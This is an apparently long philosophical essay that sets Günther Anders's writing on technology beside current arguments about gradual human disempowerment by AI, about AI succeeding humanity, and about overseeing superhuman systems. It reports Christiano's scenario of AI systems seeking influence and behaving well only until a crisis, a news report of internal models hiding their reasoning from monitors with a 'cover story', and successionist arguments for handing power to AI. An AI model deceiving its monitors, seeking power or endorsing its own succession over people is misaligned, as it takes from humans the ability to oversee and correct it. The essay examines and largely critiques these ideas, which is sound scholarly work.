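Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, but helps much less with what they can't. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, so automated law enforcement might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People would correct such problems for a while, but eventually the corrections would become so complicated that people had to leave those to machines too. He didn't expect a clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. In the second half of the story, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well only until a crisis makes it safe for them to stop.

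The first half of Christiano's account recalls Anders's "Electric Brain", which accepted only quantities. But Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to align AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its users asked.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that a partial loss of control would not last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to align the next ones and repair the damage, but if people had already lost the power to repair it, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow phase might be short, perhaps a year or so.

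This objection also applies to Kulveit and colleagues, and it is probably the hardest one for them to answer. Their argument allows for obedient AI, which people could ask for help protecting their influence. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people may be unwilling to ask, because a company that uses its AI to protect human influence may lose to one that uses it to cut costs, and countries face the same problem with their rivals. This competition makes coordination difficult, but it doesn't show that coordination would fail when the people involved have very capable AI advisers.

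*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption does need a defence, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and political order, and a society with mass unemployment might not keep all of them going. The scenario is most plausible if AI takes over the upkeep of its own supplies before the disruption becomes serious.

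The word "gradual" is also doubtful. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which steady progress in AI can reduce the human share of work smoothly if people and machines work in the same firms. If some firms employ only people and others use only machines, the same progress can put all the human firms out of business at once, when machine production becomes cheaper. A government watching employment for an early warning might then see almost no change until it was too late.

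*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on a system from losing control of it. People depend on sewers, for example, but still decide where to build them. On this account, permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Kulveit and colleagues explain the first loss much more fully than the second.

### "The world is overmanned"

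Anders makes his version of the economic argument in the 1979 introduction to volume 2 and in a 1977 chapter on labour. His main claim is that the "workers quotient", the number of workers needed to supply a hundred people, falls towards zero as managers make their firms more efficient.

He also anticipated the claim that displaced workers will have nowhere to go. He calls it an illusion that industry eventually absorbed the home workers and farm labourers whom machines displaced in the early nineteenth century, and that the crisis was then over. He thinks the crisis lay dormant for a century and a half, and that "this time there will be no refuge". He dismisses retraining because a printer who learns another trade will find that it is shedding workers too. But even if every existing industry sheds workers, new industries can hire them, as largely happened after 1979. Kulveit and colleagues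 make a better argument for much the same claim about AI, which depends on AI doing the new jobs as well.

The quotient is easier to assess as a formula. If each person wants *s* units of goods and each worker produces *p*, then

WQ = 100 × *s* / *p*

The quotient falls only if output per worker grows faster than people's wants. If both double, a hundred people still need as many workers as before. Anders saw this and thought people would run out of new wants first. He asks what more anyone could desire after buying a pen that writes underwater. Industry uses advertising to create new wants, and so new jobs, but in his view it can't do this without limit. His forecast about work therefore depends on the claim that people can "need too little", which he presents as another version of the Promethean gap.

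The table gives an invented series for a society of a hundred people, all able to work. In the last column, every worker goes on strike, and employers fill as many of the jobs as they can with people who were out of work.

| Output per worker | Wants per person | Workers quotient | People without work | Production the strike stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 60 | 40 | 33% |
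| 10 | 3 | 30 | 70 | none |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 96 | none |

In the first row, 80 workers walk out and 20 people can replace them, so 60 of the 80 jobs stay empty. Once the quotient reaches 50, there is a replacement for every striker. On these assumptions, workers lose the power to strike while the economy still needs half of them.

The assumptions are pessimistic, since some of the unemployed would refuse to break a strike and many couldn't do the work. If only four people know how to run the machines that supply everyone, those four can cut off the supply by striking. Automation could therefore make strikes more powerful for a time.

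Anders doubted that the last workers would use this power. He expected them to sit alone at control panels, waiting for a green light to turn red, and he wondered whether people who worked like that would understand the word "comrade". He thought they would get their sense of solidarity from football instead. AI would weaken their position further if it could monitor the panels, and Kulveit and colleagues list unions among those who would lose leverage to AI.

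Anders tells a fable about what might replace strikes, though he doesn't analyse how they lose their force. In Molussia, an imaginary country he often uses for such stories, unemployed people occupy automated factories and demand to be allowed to work. He calls these occupations "negative strikes". The occupiers have no labour to withhold, so they can only get in the way. The executives kill them with weapons that leave the factories intact, and the chronicles suggest that the deaths were not unwelcome. The fable is a much cruder version of Kulveit and colleagues' idea of an automated state that no longer fears its citizens.

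But the two arguments differ about why this is bad. Anders mainly worries about empty time. A society with a quotient of 30 could let everyone work 30% of the usual hours, and he defines an "hour quotient" for how long a person must work each day to live. Sharing the work this way would not satisfy him, because he thinks people need the effort and pleasure of labour and can't fill their days with television. Kulveit and colleagues would worry even if everyone enjoyed the leisure, because people whose work nobody needs have lost a source of power.

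### Technology as the subject of history

In the preface to volume 2, Anders calls technology the subject of history and people merely "co-historical". He means that technology sets the conditions for everything else, including politics, not that engineers are in charge. He says it is wrong to think of the atomic bomb as one item in the political situation, because politics now takes place in a world that the bomb has changed.

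This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues expect of democracy. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. People would keep formal authority, but most decisions would follow from advice they couldn't check.

The later claim is easier to test than Anders's because influence can shrink by degrees. Anders treats the change as complete and irrevocable, so there is no further change to track. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, though only as a conceptual shorthand.

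The Vietnam War was a rough test of Anders's thesis, and he candidly reports the result in a footnote. He had expected the United States to win because he believed technology had already triumphed, but North Vietnam won. He then argues that the defeat hardly mattered, since American technological supremacy survived it and the victors were still struggling in 1978. That may be true, but a theory compatible with both victory and defeat for the more advanced army predicts very little about who makes history.

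Anders is more cautious in his motto for the volume. He writes that people must interpret how the world is changing so that it does not keep changing without them and finally become "a world without us". Here he treats the loss of control as something people might still prevent, and like Kulveit and colleagues, he has it come before the end of humanity.

### Does the economy need anyone to eat?

In Anders's account, the one thing machines will always need people for is consuming what they make, because otherwise production stops. He rewrites the Lord's Prayer twice to show this. If people were honest, he says, they would pray for their daily hunger, to keep the bakeries busy. But since the products are really the ones in need, the prayer should be "Give us this day our daily eaters".

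Among present-day views, this is closest to what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over existing jobs without changing the basic structure of the economy, so people still take part in it, "if only as consumers".

Anders's version has a gap, because if hardly anyone earns a wage, hardly anyone can buy the bread. He mentions the welfare state as a possible answer but thinks it unlikely to survive. Kulveit and colleagues start from this gap. They argue that without redistribution on a new scale, people lose their wages and then their place as customers, and firms turn to customers who can pay. In an economy that AI systems largely run, those customers could be other AI systems, which need electricity, chips and buildings.

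People could lose importance in this way while growing richer. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that people buy 70 of every 100 units an economy produces and AI operations use the other 30. Human consumption grows by 3% a year and AI operations by 20%. After 20 years people consume about 126 units, 80% more, but AI operations use 1,150, so the human share has dropped from 70% to about 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the absolute form in its model of gradual loss of control, where displaced workers can't pay for what they need to survive.

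Anders had already described how the arms industry comes close to producing things for nobody. When one country builds weapons, its rival has to build better ones, and the first country must then respond. Each side's weapons create the demand for the other's, without any consumer wanting them. He even says that if the Soviet Union had not existed, the United States would have had to invent it. He treats weapons as an especially absurd case of production for its own sake and doesn't ask whether the rest of the economy could work the same way.

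Anders also casts doubt on the first step of the later argument, that being needed has protected people. The people in his books are still needed as workers and buyers, but they have very little power. Industry shapes their wants to suit its products, and he describes holidaymakers with spear guns as unpaid employees of the firms that make the guns. If he is right, this protection has always been weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

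He is at least partly right, since a farmer needs his cattle and still treats them as he likes. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate, and it helps if they know what they want to get by refusing. Kulveit and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. But they can still insist that a system that needs people has to at least feed them, which it might not do if it didn't need them.

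### What the evidence on jobs can settle

People still have both roles in the economy, as consumers and as workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. The second figure is some evidence against Anders's thesis, because if firms had needed steadily fewer workers, one would expect workers to have lost bargaining power and their share of income to have fallen. But it is little evidence about the effects of AI, because most of that century came before AI.

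In AI companies, people and machines mostly work together. At Google DeepMind, for example, most code changes still needed a person's help in October 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with such mixed teams before they compete with AI alone, and warns that the teams' output may already drift away from human values. Programmers who steer AI do more than Anders's watchmen, who only wait for a light to change. However, the share of code changes that need a person's help doesn't show how many programmers Google DeepMind needs.

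*The Agentic Economy* (2026) asks whether labour data show jobs disappearing or people moving between them. Even a clear answer would not favour either Anders or Kulveit and colleagues over the other, because both expect jobs to disappear. Nor would good wages, since Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete.

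A better test would be how much of the economy's output people end up using. A data centre that answers people's questions still has eaters in Anders's sense, but one that only designs and runs other data centres doesn't. For now, the economy looks more like the one Anders described, with people at the end of nearly every production chain. It would also look like this in the early stages of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

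### Do the machines do this, or their owners?

Marxists object that Anders blames machines for what their owners do. Dawsey criticises the lack of any account of capital in Anders and asks who could resist the rule of machines if workers have adapted to it. He suspects Anders of "fetishism", or mistaking a relationship between people for a power that belongs to things. Toscano, in *The Promethean Gap*, would supplement Anders with Marx's idea of the organic composition of capital, roughly how much firms spend on machinery compared with labour. In Marx's theory, the drive for profit keeps raising this ratio, so capitalism itself causes machines to dwarf workers. Fuchs is more generous and reads Anders's "world machine" as another name for global capitalism.

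Some of Anders's evidence supports the objection. He says a capitalist economy doesn't keep everyone in work because higher profits require fewer jobs. He also cites a 1977 magazine report about a farmer called Groth, who raised 2,000 pigs a year with half an hour's work a day and then went hunting. Anders calls this a new kind of unemployment, one that a person can afford. But Groth could afford it because he owned the farm, whereas a printer who has lost his job has just as little to do and no such property to provide an income.

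Anders replied that rival economic systems were converging. In his view, assembly-line work was the same under socialism, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could exist without telephones and reactors. He therefore expected workers to remain unfree after capitalism. The socialist countries did have much less unemployment, but he attributed this to backward technology and thought the difference would disappear as they caught up.

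That explanation never got a proper test, because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The similarities he noticed were real, and they show that changing the owner is not enough to free workers from an assembly line. But Soviet planners were in an arms race with the United States and had good reason to copy its industry. Rivalry between states could have made the two systems alike even if technology has no direction of its own.

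The same dispute now concerns who would hold power once most people had lost it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the common worry that AI will concentrate power in a few hands, but they raise the possibility that even those few might lose it, because AI systems could work too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to supervise. Christiano imagines investors in very profitable companies who try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

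Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument that owning capital does not guarantee power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy, for example, was rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost ground to entrepreneurs. A Marxist could accept this example, because the aristocrats lost to other people, who then owned the factories. For the example to support the claim that everyone could lose control, AI systems would have to take the place of the entrepreneurs.

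The two outcomes would look similar at first. Take an army without soldiers. In both cases, a government has replaced people who might refuse an order with machines. If the machines obey, whoever commands them has more power than any previous ruler. Christiano describes the other case, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens. Democratic control of AI companies, or much wider ownership of them, would help against the first danger but do little about the second, because the new owners would control the machines no better than the old ones did.

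## Does Promethean shame explain the wish that AI should succeed humanity?

Kulveit and colleagues assume that people would lose something of great value if AI displaced them. A small group in and around the AI industry disagrees, and some of its members would accept human extinction if the machines that came afterwards were good enough. Several readers of Anders think he explained this attitude in 1956, when he described the shame people feel at having been born rather than made, though he later came to doubt that this shame exists. His explanation works fairly well for people who want to become machines, but much less well for those who want machines to replace humanity, and it doesn't answer their arguments.

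### Ashamed of having been born

Anders believed he had first seen this shame in 1942, when he visited an exhibition of machines with an acquaintance he calls T. Whenever one of the more complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed to have brought his hands, such clumsy and old-fashioned tools, among precise ones. The encyclopedia article *Günther Anders* quotes his definition of this shame as shame at the "humiliatingly high quality of fabricated things".

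Anders thought T.'s trouble went deeper than clumsiness, which practice could have reduced. An engineer decides on a machine's properties before it exists, but nobody, including T., chose the properties of T.'s hands. The philosopher Babette Babich, in an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center, calls this "the shame of a navel". Robert Bellafiore, writing in Compact in September 2026, quotes Anders's distinction between shame and guilt. A guilty person could have acted differently, whereas an ashamed person can't change what they are ashamed of and isn't to blame for it. Political Theology adds that this kind of shame is new because a person can feel it without another human or a god looking on.

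People who feel this shame also wish to be more like the product. A factory can repair a product, fit new parts or supply an identical copy, but nobody can do that for a person. So people become ashamed of being irreplaceable, which they might otherwise have seen as an advantage. Babich quotes a hymn Anders wrote for his imaginary Molussians, who long to stand as iron bars fitted into other iron bars, "prosthesis to prosthesis".

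Anders used the English phrase "human engineering" for attempts to alter people to meet the demands of their equipment. He called the attitude behind these attempts "arrogant self-degradation" and "hubristic humility". It is arrogant because the person takes over the job of designing human beings, and self-abasing because he designs them to suit the equipment. Successionists often sound proud, but on Anders's account a person can boast about building a superior being while thinking poorly of people, so pride alone doesn't count against a diagnosis of Promethean shame.

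### "Without us"

In a separate essay, "The Term" (*Die Frist*), Anders gives the maxim "without us!", which seems to describe successionism. The essay, included in his 1972 collection *Endzeit und Zeitenende*, is about the time humanity has left now that it can destroy itself. *Fear of AI is nothing new*, published by Writing Slowly, quotes the passage in English. Anders writes that people always aim to create things that "function perfectly without us", and that through such appliances they make themselves superfluous and "liquidate" themselves. They only ever come close to this goal, but he thinks what counts is the trend and its maxim.

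The maxim can mean doing without people's help or doing without people altogether, and the two are easy to confuse. Anyone who buys a washing machine wants it to work without their help, but they still expect to wear the clothes. Anders moves from the first meaning to the second, which requires a further premise. One such premise, from the argument for gradual disempowerment, is that institutions stop looking after people they don't need. Successionists offer a different one, that nothing important would be missing without people.

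The maxim also does not depend on shame. An employer who automates a warehouse to save on wages follows it without feeling ashamed of having been born rather than made. Desperado Philosophy nevertheless links the two, answering the question of where Promethean shame ends with "a world without us", a phrase from the motto of volume 2. Anders also thought people were carrying out the maxim without noticing, whereas successionists knowingly endorse it.

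### Moravec, Sutton and Faggella

The best-known image of successionism comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *Mind Children* (1988) expected intelligent machines to be humanity's offspring, made by human minds instead of human genes. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while, but the machines would eventually leave to seek their own fortunes, and people would "silently fade away" like aged parents. Moravec thought that little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also described how a surgeon might move a human mind into a computer piece by piece, so that some people could join the machines.

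Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, took up Moravec's argument in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He told his audience that people should prepare for succession and embrace it instead of resisting it. At a Toronto conference the same year, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that granting autonomy to advanced AI may be desirable and even necessary. He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

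1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, which seems too generous. The first shows that no single body can forbid superhuman AI, but a few governments might manage to agree on limits without any consensus about how to run the world. The fourth carries most of the weight. Intelligence helps people to get power, but the cleverest people don't generally run countries, and a very intelligent system that accepted correction could be useful to people without ruling them. (Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than the word "succession" suggests, because he counts augmented humans among the possible successors.)

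Sutton then explains why people should welcome the change. In his history of the universe, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things replicate, which means they can make copies without understanding them, as parents do when they produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Designers, he says, understand what they make and can therefore change it in more ways and at different speeds. He thinks people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring or to be horrified by them. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

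Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants AI to succeed humanity only if it is a "worthy successor", which the notes to his podcast episode with Joscha Bach, *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, describe as a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium he held in New York in September 2025. Faggella asked them to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that happens to carry it. He then asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences they can't imagine.

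Faggella's word for what matters most is "potentia". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a self-described former believer in human replacement, takes the word to mean roughly "the spark of life" and says that for Faggella people have a duty to create a superior species and step aside. *Alignment and Succession*, an essay against the view, suggests that Faggella invented a word because the existing ones fail. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A page of random letters scores higher than a page of Shakespeare because no short program will reproduce it, so anyone who says that complexity is the source of all value has to prefer the random page. A new word avoids this objection only as long as nobody defines it exactly.

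### Inevitable, permissible or good

These writers make three different claims, and a person can hold any one without the others. *Succession is inevitable* is a forecast. *Succession is permissible* means nobody would do wrong by bringing it about. *Succession is good* means the world would be better for it.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He saw no other option once superintelligence exists. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. A researcher at an AI company, possibly the same one, went further after Faggella's symposium. He told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because companies had trained the AIs on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The cosmologist Martin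 Rees makes consciousness a condition in the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

| Who | What he claims | Condition or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Teslo's source | AI will rule people | He would prefer something else |
| Sutton | Succession is inevitable, and people should be proud of it | Outcomes can be good or bad, and change should be voluntary |
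| Vox's researcher | Human extinction would be acceptable | Something of humanity survives in the training text |
| Rees | People should step aside | The AIs are conscious |
| Faggella | People should create a successor and step aside | The successor is worthy |

The forecast doesn't support either of the other claims. Everyone's death is inevitable, and few people conclude that death is good. It is also odd to urge people to welcome an event that will happen anyway. Sutton can answer that he is only advising them how to feel. But feelings affect what people do, and his first step relies on their failure to act together. If enough of them took his advice, they would be less likely to try to act together.

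Even if succession by AI would be good, it might still not be permissible, because the prospect of a better world doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. Sutton agrees, and told Patel that change should be voluntary. But it is hard to see how the succession of a whole species could be voluntary. One person can decide to have no children and leave everything to a machine, but can't decide that for other people, and in the fourth step of Sutton's argument, power passes to the most intelligent things whether or not anyone consents.

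### Whom the diagnosis fits

Anders's readers have mostly applied his concept of Promethean shame to people who want to merge with machines. Babich thinks Anders's essay anticipates, in a darker form, the enthusiasm of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects people to merge with AI at a point he calls the Singularity. Müller's *Prometheanism* (2016) pairs an annotated translation of the essay with his own study of increasingly "smart" machines.

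Bellafiore gives the fullest version of this explanation. He argues that people feel humiliated by a machine as long as it remains separate from them. Yet they keep building better machines, which makes the comparison worse each time, until they can fuse with one. They are then no longer merely born, and so have no reason left for the shame. He concludes that humanity "must debase itself totally in order to escape its debasement".

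To escape Promethean shame, a person would have to merge with the machine. Someone who dies out and leaves the world to a superior machine is still a born creature to the end, so replacement doesn't cure the shame. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) makes this distinction. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written for years against what they call pro-extinctionism in Silicon Valley, says that many people there reject replacement by AI and want posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves, with uploaded minds or machine bodies. Torres finds both groups dangerous because the present species would disappear either way, but only those who want to be transformed want what Anders described.

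The investor Peter Thiel is a good example. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recalls an interview in which Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. That wish is very close to the Molussian hymn, but it doesn't show whether Thiel is ashamed of anything, since he may simply not want to die.

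Some successionist writing does rank manufactured things above people, who are born. Moravec called people "uncomfortable halfbreeds" of biology and culture, with bodies out of step with what their minds invent. This closely resembles Anders's image of a straggling column of marchers. Sutton, who contrasts replication with design, also ranks designed things higher. Shapiro borrows a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark in which human beings can change their software by learning, but a machine can also change its hardware. Anders thought this contrast made people ashamed, but here it is a reason to admire the machine.

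Even so, the ranking fits present-day AI badly. Developers train a language model, get something they only partly understand, and then run tests to find out what it does, whereas an engineer specifies in advance what a lathe will be like. In that respect a model resembles a child more than Sutton allows, and anyone ashamed of having an unplanned nature shares that trait with the model. But the model still has the other advantages that Anders envied in products, since a company can copy it exactly and the copies don't age.

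Most successionists also want the successor to be conscious, which played no part in the shame Anders described. T. lowered his eyes before machines that had no inner life. If that kind of shame were behind successionism, one would expect its supporters to accept flawless machines, conscious or not. But Rees would step aside only for conscious ones, and Faggella's flame is consciousness itself. They appeal to how good the successor's life would be. A defender of the diagnosis can reply that people hide their shame and give these reasons to avoid admitting it. That may be true of some successionists. But if every other reason counts as a disguise for shame, nothing a successionist says could be evidence against the diagnosis.

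Other explanations also fit. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that ideas spread if they relieve the pain. Successionism relieves it by presenting a catastrophe as desirable, heroic or at least unavoidable. This fits Teslo's source, who sounded resigned. It may also fit Elon Musk. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 tweet in which Musk hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for something else, a boot loader being the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Musk seems to have come to find comfort in an idea he once feared,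 although two posts from a man who enjoys provoking people are weak evidence. Kulveit's explanation fits Moravec less well, because he published his book long before most people were worried about AI risk.

*Alignment and Succession* offers a cultural explanation instead. It comes closest to Anders when it describes San Francisco as a place where the human things look squalid and the driverless cars gleam. It also blames a habit of trusting procedures over people, which lets everyone avoid responsibility by doing what the AI recommends. Anders made the same argument about his oracle machines, but shame plays no part in it. His account of responsibility may therefore explain the wish to hand over control better than his account of shame does.

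None of these explanations refutes successionism. *Alignment and Succession* grants that having a history doesn't discredit an idea, and this applies to Anders's explanation too. If shame convinced Faggella, his conviction would be poor evidence that he is right, since he would have reached it whether or not it was true. But a person who felt no shame could make the same arguments, and they would be just as strong. The same reasoning helps people who prefer humanity, because evolution probably explains their attachment to their own species, and they don't usually think that this makes the attachment worthless.

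### Does Anders have an argument on the merits?

Anders has three arguments against this wish, some stronger than others. The simplest is against inferring "we should want it" from "this will happen". In the introduction to volume 2, he objects to the rule that whatever can be made must be made, and compares it to a ban on abortion, applied to products. Hardly any successionist would state the rule so baldly. But Sutton's pride in the next stage of the universe depends a good deal on its being the next stage, and Anders is right that this gives nobody a reason to want it.

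Anders also claimed in 1979 that breeding superhumans would wrong humanity as much as breeding half-apes to tend machines. If he is right, a successor's superiority does not justify producing it, because the wrong lies in how engineers treat people in the process. That would rule out much of what Thiel hopes for. Torres similarly compares Thiel with twentieth-century eugenicists, who favoured certain groups within the species, whereas Thiel's plans would transform the species itself.

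Taken strictly, Anders's objection to using human beings as raw material rules out engineering improved humans but not building a machine successor. An AI company makes its models from chips, electricity and text. Some of that text was written by people who never agreed to its use, and their grievance is real, but training a model on a novel doesn't change the novelist.

In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026), a transhumanist, accepts gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings but wants a "strict immigration policy for machine minds". He takes his argument from Nick Agar, a philosopher he has long disagreed with, who held that people's values depend on what they are. On that view, people have no reason to want capacities that would turn them into something else, and no obligation to create beings that will replace or govern them. This is a good answer to Faggella's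 appeal to duty, but it leaves open whether people may create such beings if they like. It is also unlikely to persuade anyone who feels no special attachment to humanity. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, for example, feels no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs.

Anders's best argument comes from his view that a device is justified only by its task, and that people shouldn't be judged this way. Faggella's torch is a device in this sense. If humanity exists to carry the flame, then a better carrier makes it redundant, just as a new bulb does an old one. Anders would deny that humanity is *for* anything. Nobody made it to a specification, so it has no job to fail at. T. was embarrassed that he wasn't made, but that is a reason why the comparison with devices doesn't apply to him.

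A successionist can drop the torch metaphor and argue that conscious experience is valuable wherever it occurs, and that AIs might have more of it or better. That is a serious position, but it doesn't justify replacing humanity without another premise. If humanity's future has a value of 1 and the successor's has a value of 10 (both numbers are invented), replacement yields 10 and keeping both yields 11. Replacement is better only if the presence of people reduces the value of the successor's future by more than 1, and people don't need much of the universe. Successionists can reply that people in charge would hold the machines back, but this is an argument for people to give up control, which they could do and go on living.

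The essay's parable leads to the same conclusion. Its "forest successionist", who wants to replace real woods with superior plastic ones, is meant to sound absurd. A commenter responds by describing a better superforest, with climbable giant trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and would happily swap many existing woods for it. But even this commenter wouldn't replace all the forests on earth, "since there is value in variety".

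Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, reach a firmer conclusion than Anders's work supports. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and they consider a successor only if something like an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction. An AI with those three properties would presumably have the same value, so their principle would rule out both mistreating it and sacrificing humanity for it.

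### Does the shame exist?

*Günther Anders* notes that Anders later questioned whether Promethean shame exists, and in a footnote of 1979 he wrote that he might have to revoke the theory. He finished volume 2 that year, and its main theme is still the gap between the human faculties, so he could evidently give up the theory of shame and keep the idea of the gap. People who now use Promethean shame to explain an entire movement are more confident in the theory than he was.

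Anders's original evidence was thin. T. may have put his hands behind his back because visitors to exhibitions aren't supposed to touch things. Later writers have applied the idea more widely without supporting it better. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* suggests that the shame was "perhaps" the motive for building a thinking machine. Bellafiore finds it in plastic surgery and influencer videos as well as in the Singularity. He also sees a difficulty with extending the idea this way, because Anders's shame concerned something people could do nothing about, and technology now promises to make the body's limits optional. A person who could have the operation but hasn't may feel envy or impatience instead of shame.

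People can also fear losing their place without feeling Promethean shame, though the two can look alike. A mathematician can expect to lose a job to AI without being embarrassed at being human, just as a weaver in 1810 could hate the power loom without wishing to be a machine.

Some reactions to AI sound like more than fear of losing a job. Writing Slowly quotes the software engineer Greg Knauss, who wrote in February 2026 about machines taking over work that had belonged to "skull meat" and said that nothing he could do mattered. "Skull meat" is the kind of phrase Anders's ashamed man would use, because he despises himself the way things would despise him if they could. But Knauss says he is writing about being replaced and becoming expendable, while Anders thought people were ashamed of being *impossible* to replace. Another programmer, Manton Reece, looked at the same tools that month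 and saw a thousand ideas that software companies could now try.

Two questions would help to separate Promethean shame from the fear of losing one's place. The first is whether a guaranteed job for life would end the bad feeling, as it should for someone who fears losing their place but not for someone ashamed of what they are. The second is whether losing to a brilliant human colleague would feel any different. A programmer competing for a scarce job would lose it either way, but a human colleague was also born rather than made, so losing to them would give no cause for Promethean shame. Faggella's guests would be more informative subjects than programmers who fear for their jobs, because some of the guests build the machines and have less reason to worry about their place.

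## Does Anders's focus on human inadequacy reveal something alignment research misses?

Alignment researchers study much, but not all, of the human inadequacy that Anders describes. They know that people may be unable to follow what a superhuman AI is doing, and that the AI may change the people whose wishes it should carry out. They have less to say about why people who expect a catastrophe keep building what they think could cause it. Anders offers an explanation, though competition between companies explains much of the same behaviour.

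The argument for alignment depends on machines having goals, a premise Anders lacked. His argument about human inadequacy doesn't need it, because a person can fail to understand a machine without goals, or fail to feel responsible for it.

### Machines that do not show what they do

In volume 2, Anders calls modern machines "mute", meaning that you can't tell what they do by looking at them. You can see what a hammer or a glove is for, but a nuclear power station looks like any other factory. He recalls a European politician who toured one before it opened and asked sarcastically what could go wrong there. At Auschwitz, Anders saw containers that had held Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers, and they looked like jars of jam. He therefore thinks people can judge such machines only with their imagination, which he calls "the faculty of our time".

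A chatbot can explain itself at any length, so it is hardly mute in the ordinary sense. But Anders also calls machines "mendacious" when what people can perceive has nothing to do with what the machines do, and a chatbot's explanation can be mendacious in the same way. Developers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. An Axios report by Madison Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for their monitors. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

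People can sometimes check a machine's work without understanding it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with an unreleased version of Claude, and said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

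Nobody had to read the whole proof to check it, because a small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the final formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version appeared on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Our reader could finish that version in about a month, so people may eventually be able to follow a proof that nobody can follow at first.

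This helps anyone who has to oversee a superhuman AI, but only when there is an exact statement to check. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" in Lean, because nobody has a formal definition of deception that covers everything a model might do. Anders's worry therefore still applies to the behaviour of AI agents, though no longer to their theorems.

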